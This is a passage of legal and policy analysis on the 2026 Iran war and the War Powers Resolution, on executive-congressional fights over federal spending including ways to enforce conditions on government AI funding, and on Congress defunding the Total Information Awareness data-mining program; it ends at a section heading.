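The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, was far too large for the argument about safe drone crews to apply. Trump reported it on March 2, which made May 1 the sixty-day deadline. He ordered a ceasefire on April 7 and later extended it. But the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports from April 13, and on April 19 an American destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian-flagged ship, which Marines then boarded and seized.

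On April 30, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told senators that the sixty-day clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". The next day, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7 and that the hostilities that began on February 28 "have terminated". That day he also told reporters that he did not think the law was constitutional, as Semafor reported in *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026). He told an audience in Florida the same day that the country was in a war.

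Trump's letter gave a start date for the hostilities. Presidents have normally avoided admitting that a conflict amounted to hostilities, so that they could later argue that the sixty days had never started. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) summarizes a briefing for congressional staff at which Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, noted that a court could rely on this admission without having to define "hostilities". The administration's case then depended entirely on whether the hostilities had ended.

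That argument was weak even by the executive branch's own definitions. The 1975 letter covered situations with a serious risk from hostile fire, and a blockade enforced by gunfire during a fragile ceasefire is surely one. The Supreme Court treated a blockade as an act of war in the *Prize Cases* during the Civil War, and an OLC opinion from the Cuban Missile Crisis took the same view. *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, argued that the blockade was itself hostilities and that both sides had kept using lethal force during the ceasefire.

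On May 4 the Navy also started Project Freedom, which was to use more than 100 vessels and 15,000 service members to help merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian forces attacked American forces more than ten times in the first two days, and US forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the fighting was below the threshold for restarting "major combat operations", but the War Powers Resolution contains no such threshold. Trump suspended the project on May 6, reportedly at the request of diplomats trying to broker a peace deal.

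The administration had another argument available for Project Freedom because officials called it a defensive mission in which Americans would shoot only if shot at. A 1980 OLC opinion suggests that strictly defensive action might not count as an "introduction" of forces into hostilities. Joe Biden's administration relied on that idea when it fought the Houthis in and around the Red Sea.

A rule Congress added in 2023 leaves less room for this kind of argument. It requires a report after any incident in which US forces are involved in an attack or in hostilities, "whether in an offensive or defensive capacity", unless Congress authorized the action or another report already covers it. The rule does not start the sixty days. Anderson explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (2026) that earlier presidents who wanted to treat clashes as separate reported each one, but by early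 May Trump had not publicly submitted reports on the blockade, the seized ship or Project Freedom.

### Starting the sixty days again

Under the argument that a ceasefire ends hostilities, renewed fighting counts as a new conflict, which gives the president another sixty days. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer now at the International Crisis Group, calls this practice "salami slicing".

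In the Tanker War of 1987 and 1988, when the US Navy fought Iranian forces in the Persian Gulf, Ronald Reagan's administration pioneered the practice of reporting each clash as a separate event. It did so over at least ten months, and sometimes told Congress that it considered the matter closed. When Iran later sued at the International Court of Justice, American lawyers argued that the court should consider the clashes together, because they needed a pattern of attacks to justify the scale of the US response.

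Obama's administration similarly began by reporting its 2014 strikes against the Islamic State as distinct operations, such as protecting the Mosul Dam in Iraq. By September it was sending reports almost weekly about what had plainly become one campaign. It then argued instead that Congress had already authorized the strikes in the 2001 law against the perpetrators of the September 11 attacks. Biden's administration also filed separate reports on its strikes against Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria between October 2023 and January 2024.

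In each of these cases a president could at least say after each round that he expected no further fighting. That was much harder to say about Iran in 2026, when Trump kept threatening to resume the war. He signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran on June 17, then accused Iran of breaking it by attacking merchant ships, and ordered new strikes. In a letter dated July 10 he told Congress that hostilities had resumed on July 7. His administration regarded the letter as opening a new sixty-day window, according to Zengerle (2026), *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*. The administration reinstated the blockade on July 13.

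Even the new window closed in early September, four months after the original deadline. On November 24 Anderson still described the administration as pursuing the war. Under the restart theory, a war can continue indefinitely as long as it pauses occasionally. The fighting before the April ceasefire had lasted only 38 days.

### Votes and money, April to November

Opponents of the war lost every vote before the deadline. Anderson counted six failed joint resolutions in the Senate and two failed concurrent resolutions in the House. The closest results were 213 to 214 in the House on April 16 and 47 to 50 in the Senate on April 30. In the Senate vote, Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, changed sides and said the war had become unlawful at the sixty-day mark.

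Opposition grew after that. On May 19 the Senate voted 50 to 47 to take a joint resolution out of committee, and a House resolution failed on a tie the same month. In June both chambers adopted the concurrent resolution, which Trump ignored. He accused those who voted for it of giving comfort to Iran.

A majority was still hard to hold together. On June 16, a week before it agreed to the House's resolution, the Senate had refused by 47 to 48 to advance one of its own, the Associated Press (2026) reported. On July 23 the House passed a second concurrent resolution by 214 to 208, and a Senate measure failed the same day by 47 to 49. By then 18 American troops had died, four of them since July 17, and nearly 500 had been injured, according to Michigan Public's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war* (2026). On September 24 a Senate measure failed by 49 to 50, CBS News reported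 in *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026). The four Republicans who voted in favor were Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Rand Paul and Thom Tillis.

Trump did not have to veto any of these measures, because the concurrent resolutions did not go to him and the Senate's joint resolutions failed. Congress had not overridden either of his first-term vetoes on war powers, one in 2019 over Yemen and, according to PolitiFact, another in 2020 after he ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani.

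The Pentagon's request for about $80 billion gave the war's opponents more leverage. A bill to provide the money would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, although Republicans could try to pass it by a simple majority through a budget procedure called reconciliation. The administration also wanted a defense budget of $1.5 trillion for the following year.

By mid-July, senators opposed to the war had blocked a floor vote on the NDAA. Later that month, Majority Leader John Thune said the Senate would not immediately take up a spending measure that would largely have covered the war's cost, because the parties were still negotiating over government funding (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

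The executive branch and some judges have treated votes to fund a war as implied approval of it, even though the War Powers Resolution bars that inference. Anderson therefore advises lawmakers to state in each funding bill that it does not authorize the war.

Democrats won both chambers in November, but when they take control in January they will not have enough votes to end a Senate filibuster or override a veto on their own. They will probably have to work through a bill that Trump needs, as lawmakers did after the Yemen veto, and win over some Republicans.

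### Whether the limit still shortens wars

The limit did not end the fighting in Libya, the boat strikes or the Iran war. It may still have affected other operations, since those that presidents cut short or never started attract less attention. There is some evidence about these operations.

New York University's War Powers Resolution Reporting Project has compiled every unclassified report that presidents have filed under the law. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) uses its data to examine the nearly 40 reports of hostilities whose stated purpose was to respond to a threat, protect Americans or their property, or rescue people. Thirty of those operations ended within a day or two. Most of the rest were wars that Congress authorized, or that presidents later claimed it had authorized, such as the campaign against the Islamic State.

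Those 30 operations were short because evacuating an embassy or rescuing a hostage takes a day or two under any law, not because of the sixty-day limit. The count suggests that sixty days is far longer than most genuine emergencies require.

In *After the Rubicon* (2010), the political scientist Douglas Kriner combined case studies with a statistical analysis of American military actions. He found that Congress influences whether presidents start major military actions, how large these become and how long they last, even when it passes no law to stop them. Presidents tended to end operations sooner when the opposition party held more seats in Congress. He argues that critical hearings, proposed limits and public criticism make it more politically damaging for a president to continue.

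Such findings are hard to interpret because criticism increases when a war goes badly, and a failing war might end early anyway. The balance of seats in Congress is a better measure in this respect, because voters usually settle it before the fighting starts. Kriner's results are good evidence that Congress has influence as a political opponent, but weaker evidence that the sixty-day limit itself has an effect.

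Anderson defends the limit, arguing that presidents practice a "conspicuous compliance" in which they stretch the law's words but also adjust their operations to fit. Hegseth called Project Freedom temporary and "separate and distinct" from the main war. Trump promised to keep Congress informed under a law whose validity he disputed. The deadline also gave Collins a reason to break with her party without opposing the war's aims. But the administration resumed bombing in July with a new letter, so by then it seems to have been adjusting its labels more than its conduct.

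Another sixty-day rule took effect without any argument over definitions. *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026) reports that on June 3 federal watchdogs began the review that the law requires once such an operation lasts more than sixty days. Officials still maintained at the time that the hostilities were over. Nobody in the administration fought over the review, perhaps because a review cannot stop a war.

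The courts might still enforce the limit. Earlier suits often failed because Congress as a body had not opposed the president, but since June it has. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court also held that judges should decide whether a president has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs. A suit would need a plaintiff whom the war has harmed. Anderson and the other experts at the Brookings briefing thought service members sent into danger had the strongest claim.

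### A ninety-day campaign by autonomous aircraft

The competing definitions give very different results when aircraft have no crew. Suppose a president orders autonomous aircraft to bomb targets in a foreign country every day for ninety days, and Congress does not vote on the campaign. The aircraft take off from ships beyond the range of the country's weapons. Its army shoots some of them down, but no American is in danger.

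| Test | Are the strikes hostilities? | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, 1973 | Yes, from the first day at the latest | A report within 48 hours and an end by about day 62 |
| State Department, 1975 | Unclear, because the enemy fires only at machines | An end by about day 62 if machines count as "units" of the armed forces |
| Obama administration, 2011 | Probably, if the United States bombs heavily and alone; probably not, if it strikes rarely in support of allies | Depends on the scale of the campaign |
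| Trump administration, 2025 | No, because no service member is in harm's way | No sixty-day limit |

The deadline falls on day 62 because the president has 48 hours to report before the sixty days begin. He could normally claim up to thirty more days, which would extend the deadline to day 92 and cover the whole campaign. To do so, he must certify that the safety of the forces requires their continued use while they withdraw, which would be hard to certify with no one to bring home. Because the extension is meant to protect soldiers, the law would be stricter in this respect for a campaign without them.

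The 1975 reading has the odd effect of limiting the president less when the enemy is weaker. Bombing a country with air defenses arguably involves an exchange of fire, because the country can shoot back, while bombing a country without them is entirely one-sided and may not count as hostilities at all.

Two of the four Libya factors, low exposure and a low risk of escalation without ground troops, would favor the president in almost any campaign of this kind. Three months of daily bombing would probably still fail the other two, limited mission and limited means, but the claim about the boat strikes would exempt even that campaign from the sixty-day limit. The president could also divide the ninety days into three rounds of thirty, with a ceasefire after each. This would be easy for a force that needs no rest and has no morale to lose.

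Congress would probably learn of the campaign, because the 2023 rule requires a report of any attack involving the armed forces, even if they are in no danger. But Congress would have few ways to stop the campaign. No service member would be in danger, so a lawsuit would lack the plaintiffs with the strongest claim. There would be no American deaths to change votes, and perhaps no request for extra money that Congress could block.

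Probably few wars would look like this. In the Iran war, American forces did much of their fighting from the air and at sea, but 13 service members had died by early May, and a majority of American sites in the region had reportedly been damaged. An enemy with missiles can reach the ships and bases that autonomous aircraft fly from. The assumption of complete safety holds mainly against opponents who cannot strike back, such as the crews of small boats, and those are also the wars a president would find easiest to start.

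### The National Security Powers Act

In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy (Democrat), Mike Lee (Republican) and Bernie Sanders (independent) proposed replacing the War Powers Resolution with a stricter law. Their National Security Powers Act defines hostilities as any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against US forces, even if the force is remote or intermittent. Covering remote force would answer the claim about the boat strikes, and covering intermittent force is aimed at restarts.

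The bill would also bar the president from starting offensive hostilities without authorization and shorten the limit for defensive action from sixty days to twenty. If he did not comply, money for the operation would stop automatically, so Congress would not have to vote to cut it off or override a veto. Officials who kept spending would violate the Antideficiency Act. A similar House bill, by Representative Jim McGovern, would also make it easier to bring war powers disputes to court.

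Under this bill, the ninety-day campaign would be unlawful from its first day unless it responded to an attack or an immediate threat of one. Even a defensive campaign would have to end after about twenty days. The ban on spending would apply whatever the aircraft cost. The Navy's blockade of Iran would be harder to classify when no one was firing, although the April 19 incident would have qualified.

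The weak point is enforcement, because although the cut-off is automatic on paper, someone in the government has to decide that an operation is offensive, or that twenty days have passed, before the money stops. As with other funding limits, the president's own lawyers would normally decide this, and the boat strikes show how far they may go to find an exception. A clear definition would leave them less room and make the officials who sign the payments more nervous about relying on their opinion. The cut-off also applies to activities by "United States forces", which leaves the same doubt about the CIA as the August 1973 text on Cambodia. McGovern's provision on the courts may matter more than it first seems, since it would let a judge disagree with the president's lawyers.

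The other problem is that a campaign can finish before the time limit expires. Shortening the limit helps only in part, because twenty days of intensive strikes by autonomous aircraft could still do a great deal of damage. The ban on unauthorized offensive operations is supposed to prevent such campaigns, but presidents routinely describe their operations as defensive.

The executive branch has serious arguments for keeping more freedom to use force. Presidents must sometimes act within hours to repel an attack or rescue citizens, and with a fixed deadline, an enemy knows how long it needs to hold out. Under a broad definition of hostilities, an enemy could start the sixty-day clock by firing at a ship on a routine patrol. Drone strikes may also replace something worse, if a president who could not quietly use them would send troops instead. And Congress may be too divided or too afraid of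 the vote to act, so that a justified operation would end by default.

Some presidents have also called the limit unconstitutional. Richard Nixon did so when he vetoed the Resolution, and Trump has said much the same. The executive branch's own lawyers have mostly disagreed. In 1980 OLC concluded that Congress may, as a general matter, impose the sixty-day limit, and in 1993 it said the limit would be valid in most circumstances. Those opinions do not settle whether a twenty-day limit would leave enough room for a president's power to repel attacks.

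Just Security replies that Congress can move quickly when the danger is real. It declared war on Japan one day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But almost nobody in Congress opposed either measure, so these votes are somewhat weak evidence of how quickly it would act on a real but disputed threat. Congress might argue for twenty days without voting, and the president could then fairly complain that inaction is a poor way to decide whether a war should end.

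The argument for giving the president more time is much stronger when soldiers are in the field and a sudden stop might get them killed. It is weakest for a campaign by autonomous aircraft, which can stop without that danger.

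## The disputes over federal spending in 2025 and 2026

The National Security Powers Act would end an unauthorized war by cutting off its funding, which works only if officials obey spending laws. Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has withheld billions of dollars that Congress provided and spent other funds on purposes Congress had not approved.

In *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, Bagenstos, a Michigan law professor who was the White House budget office's top lawyer under Biden, explains why officials used to obey Congress on spending even though judges rarely made them. Agencies had to ask the same committees for money every year, and a committee could cut the budget of an agency that had ignored its wishes. Bagenstos considers this arrangement "all but dead".

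### Running out the clock

On his first day back in office, Trump ordered agencies to pause foreign aid and money from two of Biden's main spending laws. A week later the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies to pause nearly all federal grants. Judges blocked that freeze, but agencies kept canceling grants one program at a time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found that the National Institutes of Health had unlawfully withheld money after ending more than 1,800 grants. In September 2026 the Associated Press put the total of grants cut or frozen at $177 billion, according to fedbudgetguy's running digest of budget news, *recent developments impoundment rescissions*.

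In July 2025 Congress agreed to Trump's request to cancel $9 billion in spending, the first successful use of the Impoundment Control Act's rescission procedure since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could undo parts of spending deals that had needed Democratic votes. Bagenstos asks why a minority party would keep making such deals.

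At the end of August 2025, the administration moved to cancel funding without a vote in Congress. Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, including $3.2 billion for development programs and $900 million for the United Nations, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid* (2025). The Impoundment Control Act lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, but much of this money would expire sooner, on September 30. The administration claimed that it could withhold the money until then, whatever Congress did. This is called a pocket rescission, and no president had tried one in nearly fifty years.

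Judge Amir Ali ruled that the administration could choose how to spend the foreign aid but not whether to spend it, and ordered it to commit $4 billion by September 30, when the money would expire. On September 26 the Supreme Court suspended his order, 6 to 3, as OPB reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump to withhold $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025). The majority thought the Impoundment Control Act probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit, and gave more weight to the president's control of foreign policy than to the harm the groups claimed. Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Court had decided in less than three weeks, without hearing oral argument. The majority called its decision a "preliminary view", CBS News reported, and did not rule on whether pocket rescissions are legal. But the money expired four days later, so the administration succeeded in withholding it.

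On September 25, 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year and with the House away until after the November elections, Trump again canceled money Congress had approved. He cut $810 million from 11 accounts, including $567 million for refugee resettlement (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Trump's $810 Million in Funding Cuts Are Unconstitutional*). Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called it "a clear violation of the law" and said OMB had deliberately held the money for months. Yet Republican leaders had earlier refused to ban cancellation requests made in the last quarter of the fiscal year (The UnPopulist, 2026, *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*). Majority Leader Thune told reporters he expected the courts to have the final word.

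### Paying the troops during a shutdown

Some government funding lapsed on October 1, 2025, which began the longest shutdown in US history. Service members had to keep working, but Congress had not provided money for their pay. The administration paid them on October 15 anyway, using about $8 billion of unspent research and development money. Trump had ordered the Pentagon to use funds with a logical relationship to military pay. That relationship is a weak justification, because Congress funds military pay through separate accounts. Under a long-standing rule that GAO applies, an agency may not use a general account for something that has its own account.

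The Pentagon also accepted $130 million from an anonymous donor on the condition that it go toward pay and benefits. This was only about $100 for each active-duty service member, but like the private donations for the Contras, it was outside money for something that Congress had not funded at the time. In *The Power of the Purse I*, Super (2026) describes other private money, including donations for a White House ballroom from companies seeking favorable regulatory decisions. Super, a Georgetown law professor, argues that such money belongs in the Treasury.

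Paying the troops was popular, and few members of Congress wanted to stop it. But missed military paychecks are one of the strongest pressures to end a shutdown. If a president can choose which employees to pay, refusing to fund the government gives Congress much less leverage over him.

In 2026 the administration used other money in ways that Congress had not intended. Senators suspected in June that it had moved $352 million from Secret Service staffing and training to the ballroom. A month before the midterm elections, the White House announced $90 payments to more than 20 million older Americans, using about $2 billion set aside for improving Medicare. The Justice Department announced a $1.776 billion fund as part of a settlement of Trump's lawsuits against his own government. Super describes the fund as a way to pay the president's political allies without proof that the government owes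 them anything. The money was to come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent account for paying legal claims, so Congress would not have had to vote on it.

### Money that lasts for years

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Republicans passed through reconciliation in July 2025, provided roughly $150 billion for defense and $170 billion for immigration and border enforcement. Most of the money remains available until September 2029. The Constitution limits army funding to two years, but government lawyers have long held that this limit does not cover weapons and equipment.

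An activity with annual funding stops if Congress does nothing, but one with four years of money continues unless opponents pass a law to take the money back, which the president can veto. This weakens one of Bagenstos's suggestions, to block detention money for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) until the administration spends what Congress provided for foreign aid or medical research. The 2025 law gave ICE about $45 billion for detention, so the threat would have little force until that runs out. When Congress left the Department of Homeland Security out of the full-year spending laws it passed in early February 2026, the department's immigration agencies could still use their 2025 money.

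Senate appropriators have criticized one-time money, though mostly for another reason. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the administration had again moved core defense programs out of the annual budget. The administration wanted $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multiyear munitions contracts, which the committee called "at best, a contradiction in terms". Manufacturers need steady orders before they build factories, and stopgap spending laws do not extend one-time programs. The committee also noted that agencies had committed only half of the 2025 defense money almost a year after Congress passed the law.

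The committee worried more about instability than about its own loss of control, but its figure also implies that the Pentagon could still commit roughly $75 billion without another vote. Congress wrote the terms for that money in 2025, before the boat strikes and the Iran war, and has no yearly occasion to change them.

### The administration's case and its critics

In a letter sent on the last full day of Trump's first term, OMB Director Russell Vought argued that Congress and GAO exaggerate Congress's power over money and intrude on the president's powers. He has since said that the Impoundment Control Act is unconstitutional. He also makes a narrower argument that accepts the act and relies on its text, which lets the president withhold money for 45 days and makes no exception for the end of the fiscal year. Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* defends the 2025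 request in similar terms, describing the withholding as temporary while Congress considered the request.

GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, a letter to congressional leaders on the 2026 request, cites another part of the same text, which requires the president to make the money available unless Congress passes a bill canceling it. An agency cannot comply after the money has expired. Bagenstos adds that Congress passed the act to limit a president's refusal to spend, so it would be odd to read it as permission to refuse. Devin O'Connor, a budget analyst at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, told Talking Points Memo, in *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress*, that a late request is "like a confession of a crime". The act requires a president to send the request as soon as he plans not to use the money, so waiting until September suggests he broke the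 law earlier.

GAO's reading is much stronger. The administration's best argument in 2025 was that courts should be slow to interfere with foreign policy. That argument does not help it defend the 2026 cancellation, which mostly affected domestic spending.

Super makes a wider criticism. He argues that control of money covers what the government does and does not collect and what it does and does not spend, and that Trump has taken over part of each. His examples include tariffs that Congress did not pass and a tax agency too understaffed to enforce the law against the rich. He concedes that the power has not fully passed to the president, but finds it hard to name an important fiscal policy that anyone has stopped. That is somewhat overstated. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs, although only after ten months, and in July 2025 the administration released more than $5 billion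 in school funding after lawsuits and complaints from both parties.

### Who can enforce spending law

GAO investigates, publishes decisions and may sue to make an agency release money. Since 2025 it has found more than half a dozen unlawful withholdings, including one in October 2026 of more than $1 billion for education and health research. As the administration points out, GAO's legal opinions do not bind the executive because GAO belongs to the legislative branch. OMB has repeatedly told agencies to disregard those opinions, and has said it will cooperate with GAO's inquiries only when they do not impede the president's agenda.

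GAO had not sued by October 2026. Collins blamed this on the lack of a permanent head, saying an acting one is "understandably" wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. In November Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy, to lead GAO for a fifteen-year term. Goldsmith (2026, *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?*) doubts that a senior official of the office that has attacked Congress's spending power can credibly defend it. The Supreme Court's 2025 order makes the problem worse because it implies that GAO may be the only body that can sue under the Impoundment Control Act, in which case the president would have chosen the only person who could sue him under it.

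Other plaintiffs must show that the violation harmed them in particular, a requirement called standing. The Supreme Court has also increasingly sent organizations that lose grants to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages, often years later, but usually cannot restore funding in time to keep a laboratory open. Plaintiffs have still won important cases. *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (Lieberman, 2026) reports that in September 2026 judges ruled against the cancellation of teacher-training grants and the withholding of money for education research. On September 30 Judge Jia Cobb stopped $56 million for housing services from expiring under the second pocket rescission. Several states and other plaintiffs have also sued over that rescission, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026).

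A lawsuit over disclosure did better than most. Congress requires OMB to publish its apportionments, the orders that release money to agencies in stages, on a public website. OMB took the site down in March 2025, and a judge ordered it to restore it. According to *The Power of the Purse III* (Super, 2026), OMB then moved its real conditions into unpublished "spending plans", and further litigation forced it to publish the final versions. The watchdog group that sued had an advantage over most plaintiffs because the missing information was itself the harm.

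Officials who knowingly and willfully violate the Antideficiency Act face up to two years in prison. Prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone under it, but Super writes that it deterred violations for decades. Officials could turn down a request by saying that the lawyers would not allow it. Super thinks the deterrent has stopped working, because agency lawyers have lost influence, employees who refuse may lose their jobs, and officials can expect the Justice Department to ignore violations or Trump to pardon them. The Treasury's general counsel was an exception, resigning rather than carrying out the $1.776 billion plan. The threat of prosecution may still deter some officials, since a future administration could charge them if Trump does not pardon them.

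Cassidy and Swick (2026) point out in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* that Congress cannot enforce its own statutes against a president who disobeys them, and has to use appropriations, investigations or impeachment instead. Bagenstos therefore wants lawmakers to write penalties into spending bills. They could fund the government for only a couple of months at a time, stop the salaries of officials who withhold money, or set their own timetable for releasing funds so that OMB cannot delay payments.

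Congress had chances to protect its spending power in 2025 and did not. When Democrats refused to fund the government that autumn, they demanded health insurance subsidies instead. The spending laws of early 2026 included more detailed instructions, but OMB's spokeswoman said they had not compromised any of its authority to control spending. The incoming Democratic majorities will have more reason to protect Congress's power, and they can refuse to pass a spending bill, which does not require overriding a veto.

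### What this means for conditions on AI money

Most of these disputes concern money that the president refused to spend. A condition on AI would usually forbid spending instead, and a ban on spending is harder to enforce than a requirement to spend.

| Enforcer | The executive withholds money | The executive spends money on a forbidden AI system |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Can publish a finding and sue | Can publish a finding, but the Impoundment Control Act gives it no right to sue |
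| Private plaintiffs and states | Can show a loss, but may have no right to sue | Often cannot show a loss, or do not know about the system |
| Justice Department | Has no criminal penalty to apply under the Impoundment Control Act | Could prosecute under the Antideficiency Act, but would be prosecuting the president's own officials |
| Congress | Can cut other programs the president wants | Can do the same, if it learns of the spending |

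Suppose Congress barred the tax agency from using AI to choose people for audits, and the agency did it anyway. Someone the software picked could probably show harm, but would first have to find out how the agency had chosen them. If the software only helped analysts search data, perhaps nobody could sue. The agency might also have bought it cheaply with money from a general account, leaving no large payment for auditors to notice.

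Such a condition would work only if it were enforced, so Congress would have to write the enforcement into the law. It tried something similar with the Pentagon in the defense policy law for 2026, which held back a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until he delivered overdue reports and unedited video of the boat strikes. A spending law could similarly hold back money for an AI program the president wants until the agency publishes a list of its systems, and let outside groups sue for the list.

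Congress could also pay for independent testers to check government AI, but the president might withhold that money too. If he waited until the last weeks of the fiscal year, the testers could lose their funding before a court ruled on whether withholding it was legal.

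## Total Information Awareness, a data-analysis program Congress stopped funding

In 2003 Congress banned spending on Total Information Awareness (TIA), a Pentagon research program to develop software for finding terrorists by searching many databases at once. Because the ban targeted government software, it is the closest precedent for a funding limit on AI. The Pentagon closed the office that ran TIA, but parts of the program continued in the intelligence agencies, largely because Congress had written an exception into the ban.

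### What the Pentagon was building

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative research and passes the results to other agencies. In October 2001, John Poindexter, a former national security adviser involved in the Iran-Contra affair, proposed a plan to DARPA's director that he called "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism", according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 and put him in charge.

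The September 11 hijackers had bought plane tickets with credit cards, made phone calls and taken flying lessons. Each record looked innocent, but Poindexter thought that together they would have looked suspicious. Analysts would study past attacks, imagine new ones and list the steps an attacker would have to take. Software would then search government files and private data on travel, credit cards, housing and medical care for people whose records matched those steps.

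The office ran 16 projects. One, Genisys, was meant to let an analyst query many databases without knowing where the information was stored. Another, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, pulled names and relationships out of text and learned which patterns of connection were suspicious. Others translated foreign languages, recognized people by face or gait, or helped teams of analysts work together. TIA in the narrow sense was the effort to join these tools into one prototype. That effort had $10 million in fiscal 2003, while the 16 projects together had $137.5 million, so officials and critics could quote very different costs for TIA. Congress funded TIA through a broad defense research account without voting on the program itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* notes that neither of that year's defense laws mentioned the system.

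Agencies were already testing the program's tools on real intelligence as well as invented data. DARPA had set up a network centered on the Army's intelligence command. Its members included the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Investigators at Guantanamo Bay used the software to find connections in interrogation reports. By August 2003 the network had 320 users.

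A hostile *New York Times* column by William Safire brought the program to national attention in late 2002. The program would have searched everyone's records to find suspects, whereas investigators normally start with a suspect. Pentagon officials also said they expected to pass the finished tools to law enforcement.

The other worry was false alarms. The Congressional Research Service imagined a database of a million records, 5,000 of them belonging to terrorists. Its hypothetical software flagged 30 percent of the terrorists and 30 percent of everyone else, so investigators would have to check 300,000 cases to find 1,500 terrorists. These assumptions are very harsh, because a tool that flags both groups at the same rate does no better than picking names at random, though the service called them optimistic. Its credit card example is a fairer test. In that example, software caught half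 of the frauds and wrongly flagged a fifth of legitimate transactions. At those rates, software searching the same database would flag 2,500 terrorists and 199,000 innocent people, or about 80 innocent people for each terrorist. If there were only 500 terrorists, which is closer to what experts believed at the time, the ratio would be about 800 to one. DARPA replied that it would apply several checks in turn. That is reasonable if each check uses different information, but nobody had shown that it would work.

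### The Wyden amendment

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed limits on the program on January 23, 2003. Congress included them in a large spending bill, Public Law 108-7, which President George W. Bush signed on February 20.

The amendment set different rules for research and use. Research funding would end after 90 days unless the defense secretary, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence sent Congress a joint report. The report had to give the spending plan and deployment dates, assess whether such a system would work, and describe its effect on privacy. The president could prevent the cutoff by certifying that the report was impractical and that stopping the research would endanger national security.

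No agency could deploy TIA or any component of it, or transfer it to another agency, until the defense secretary had described the plan to Congress and Congress had passed both a specific authorization and a specific appropriation. These requirements did not apply to deployment for lawful military operations abroad, or for lawful foreign intelligence aimed wholly at people who were not "United States persons", a legal term that covers permanent residents as well as citizens.

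The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should not Prematurely Short-Circuit the Total Information Awareness Program* objected that Congress was restricting technology that was barely into the research stage. The objection had some merit, because DARPA developed its tools by testing them with the agencies that would eventually use them, and the amendment could have made that difficult.

The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), delivered on May 20, explained in a footnote that the program had been renamed because the old name led some people to think the system would build dossiers on US citizens. The report put the cost of the integration effort at $53.8 million over three years. The department said that tests used only lawfully obtained intelligence or synthetic data. It proposed no changes to the law and accepted that existing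 law might rule out searching some kinds of data altogether. The report also described research on safeguards, such as automatic records of who had searched for what, and software that would hide names until an analyst had permission to see them.

That was enough to keep the research money flowing, since the amendment required a report but did not require Congress to find it convincing.

### The September 2003 ban and its exception

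In July the House sought to limit the program's deployment through the next defense spending bill, while the Senate wanted to end research funding too, in an amendment printed in Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). Then the press revealed that Poindexter's office was studying a futures market in which analysts could bet on likely terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon forced him out within two weeks. Wyden said the discovery gave him another reason to press for ending the program. When the final bill passed in September, he said "the lights are out", according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

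The negotiators adopted the Senate's position. Section 8131 of the bill, in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred officials from committing money from "this or any other Act" to Total Information Awareness. The ban covered the components DARPA had developed and any successor program anywhere in the government. The negotiators also ordered DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office immediately. Only four of the office's projects could continue at DARPA: one on detecting biological attacks, two on war games and one on translation.

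This definition of software was thorough, but the same section exempted a program for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". A classified annex to the bill described that program, and the intelligence budget funded it. Agencies could deploy the tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence activities conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". This was looser than Wyden's text because it did not protect permanent residents and allowed agencies to use the tools on Americans abroad.

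The existence of the exception was public. Fox News' *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed* reported at the time that negotiators had moved some of the research to other agencies, and that a Senate aide would not say which projects, how much money or which agencies were involved. Wyden correctly told reporters that Americans at home would no longer be targets of TIA. A lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, also correctly said that other agencies could still do similar research.

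### What moved to the intelligence agencies

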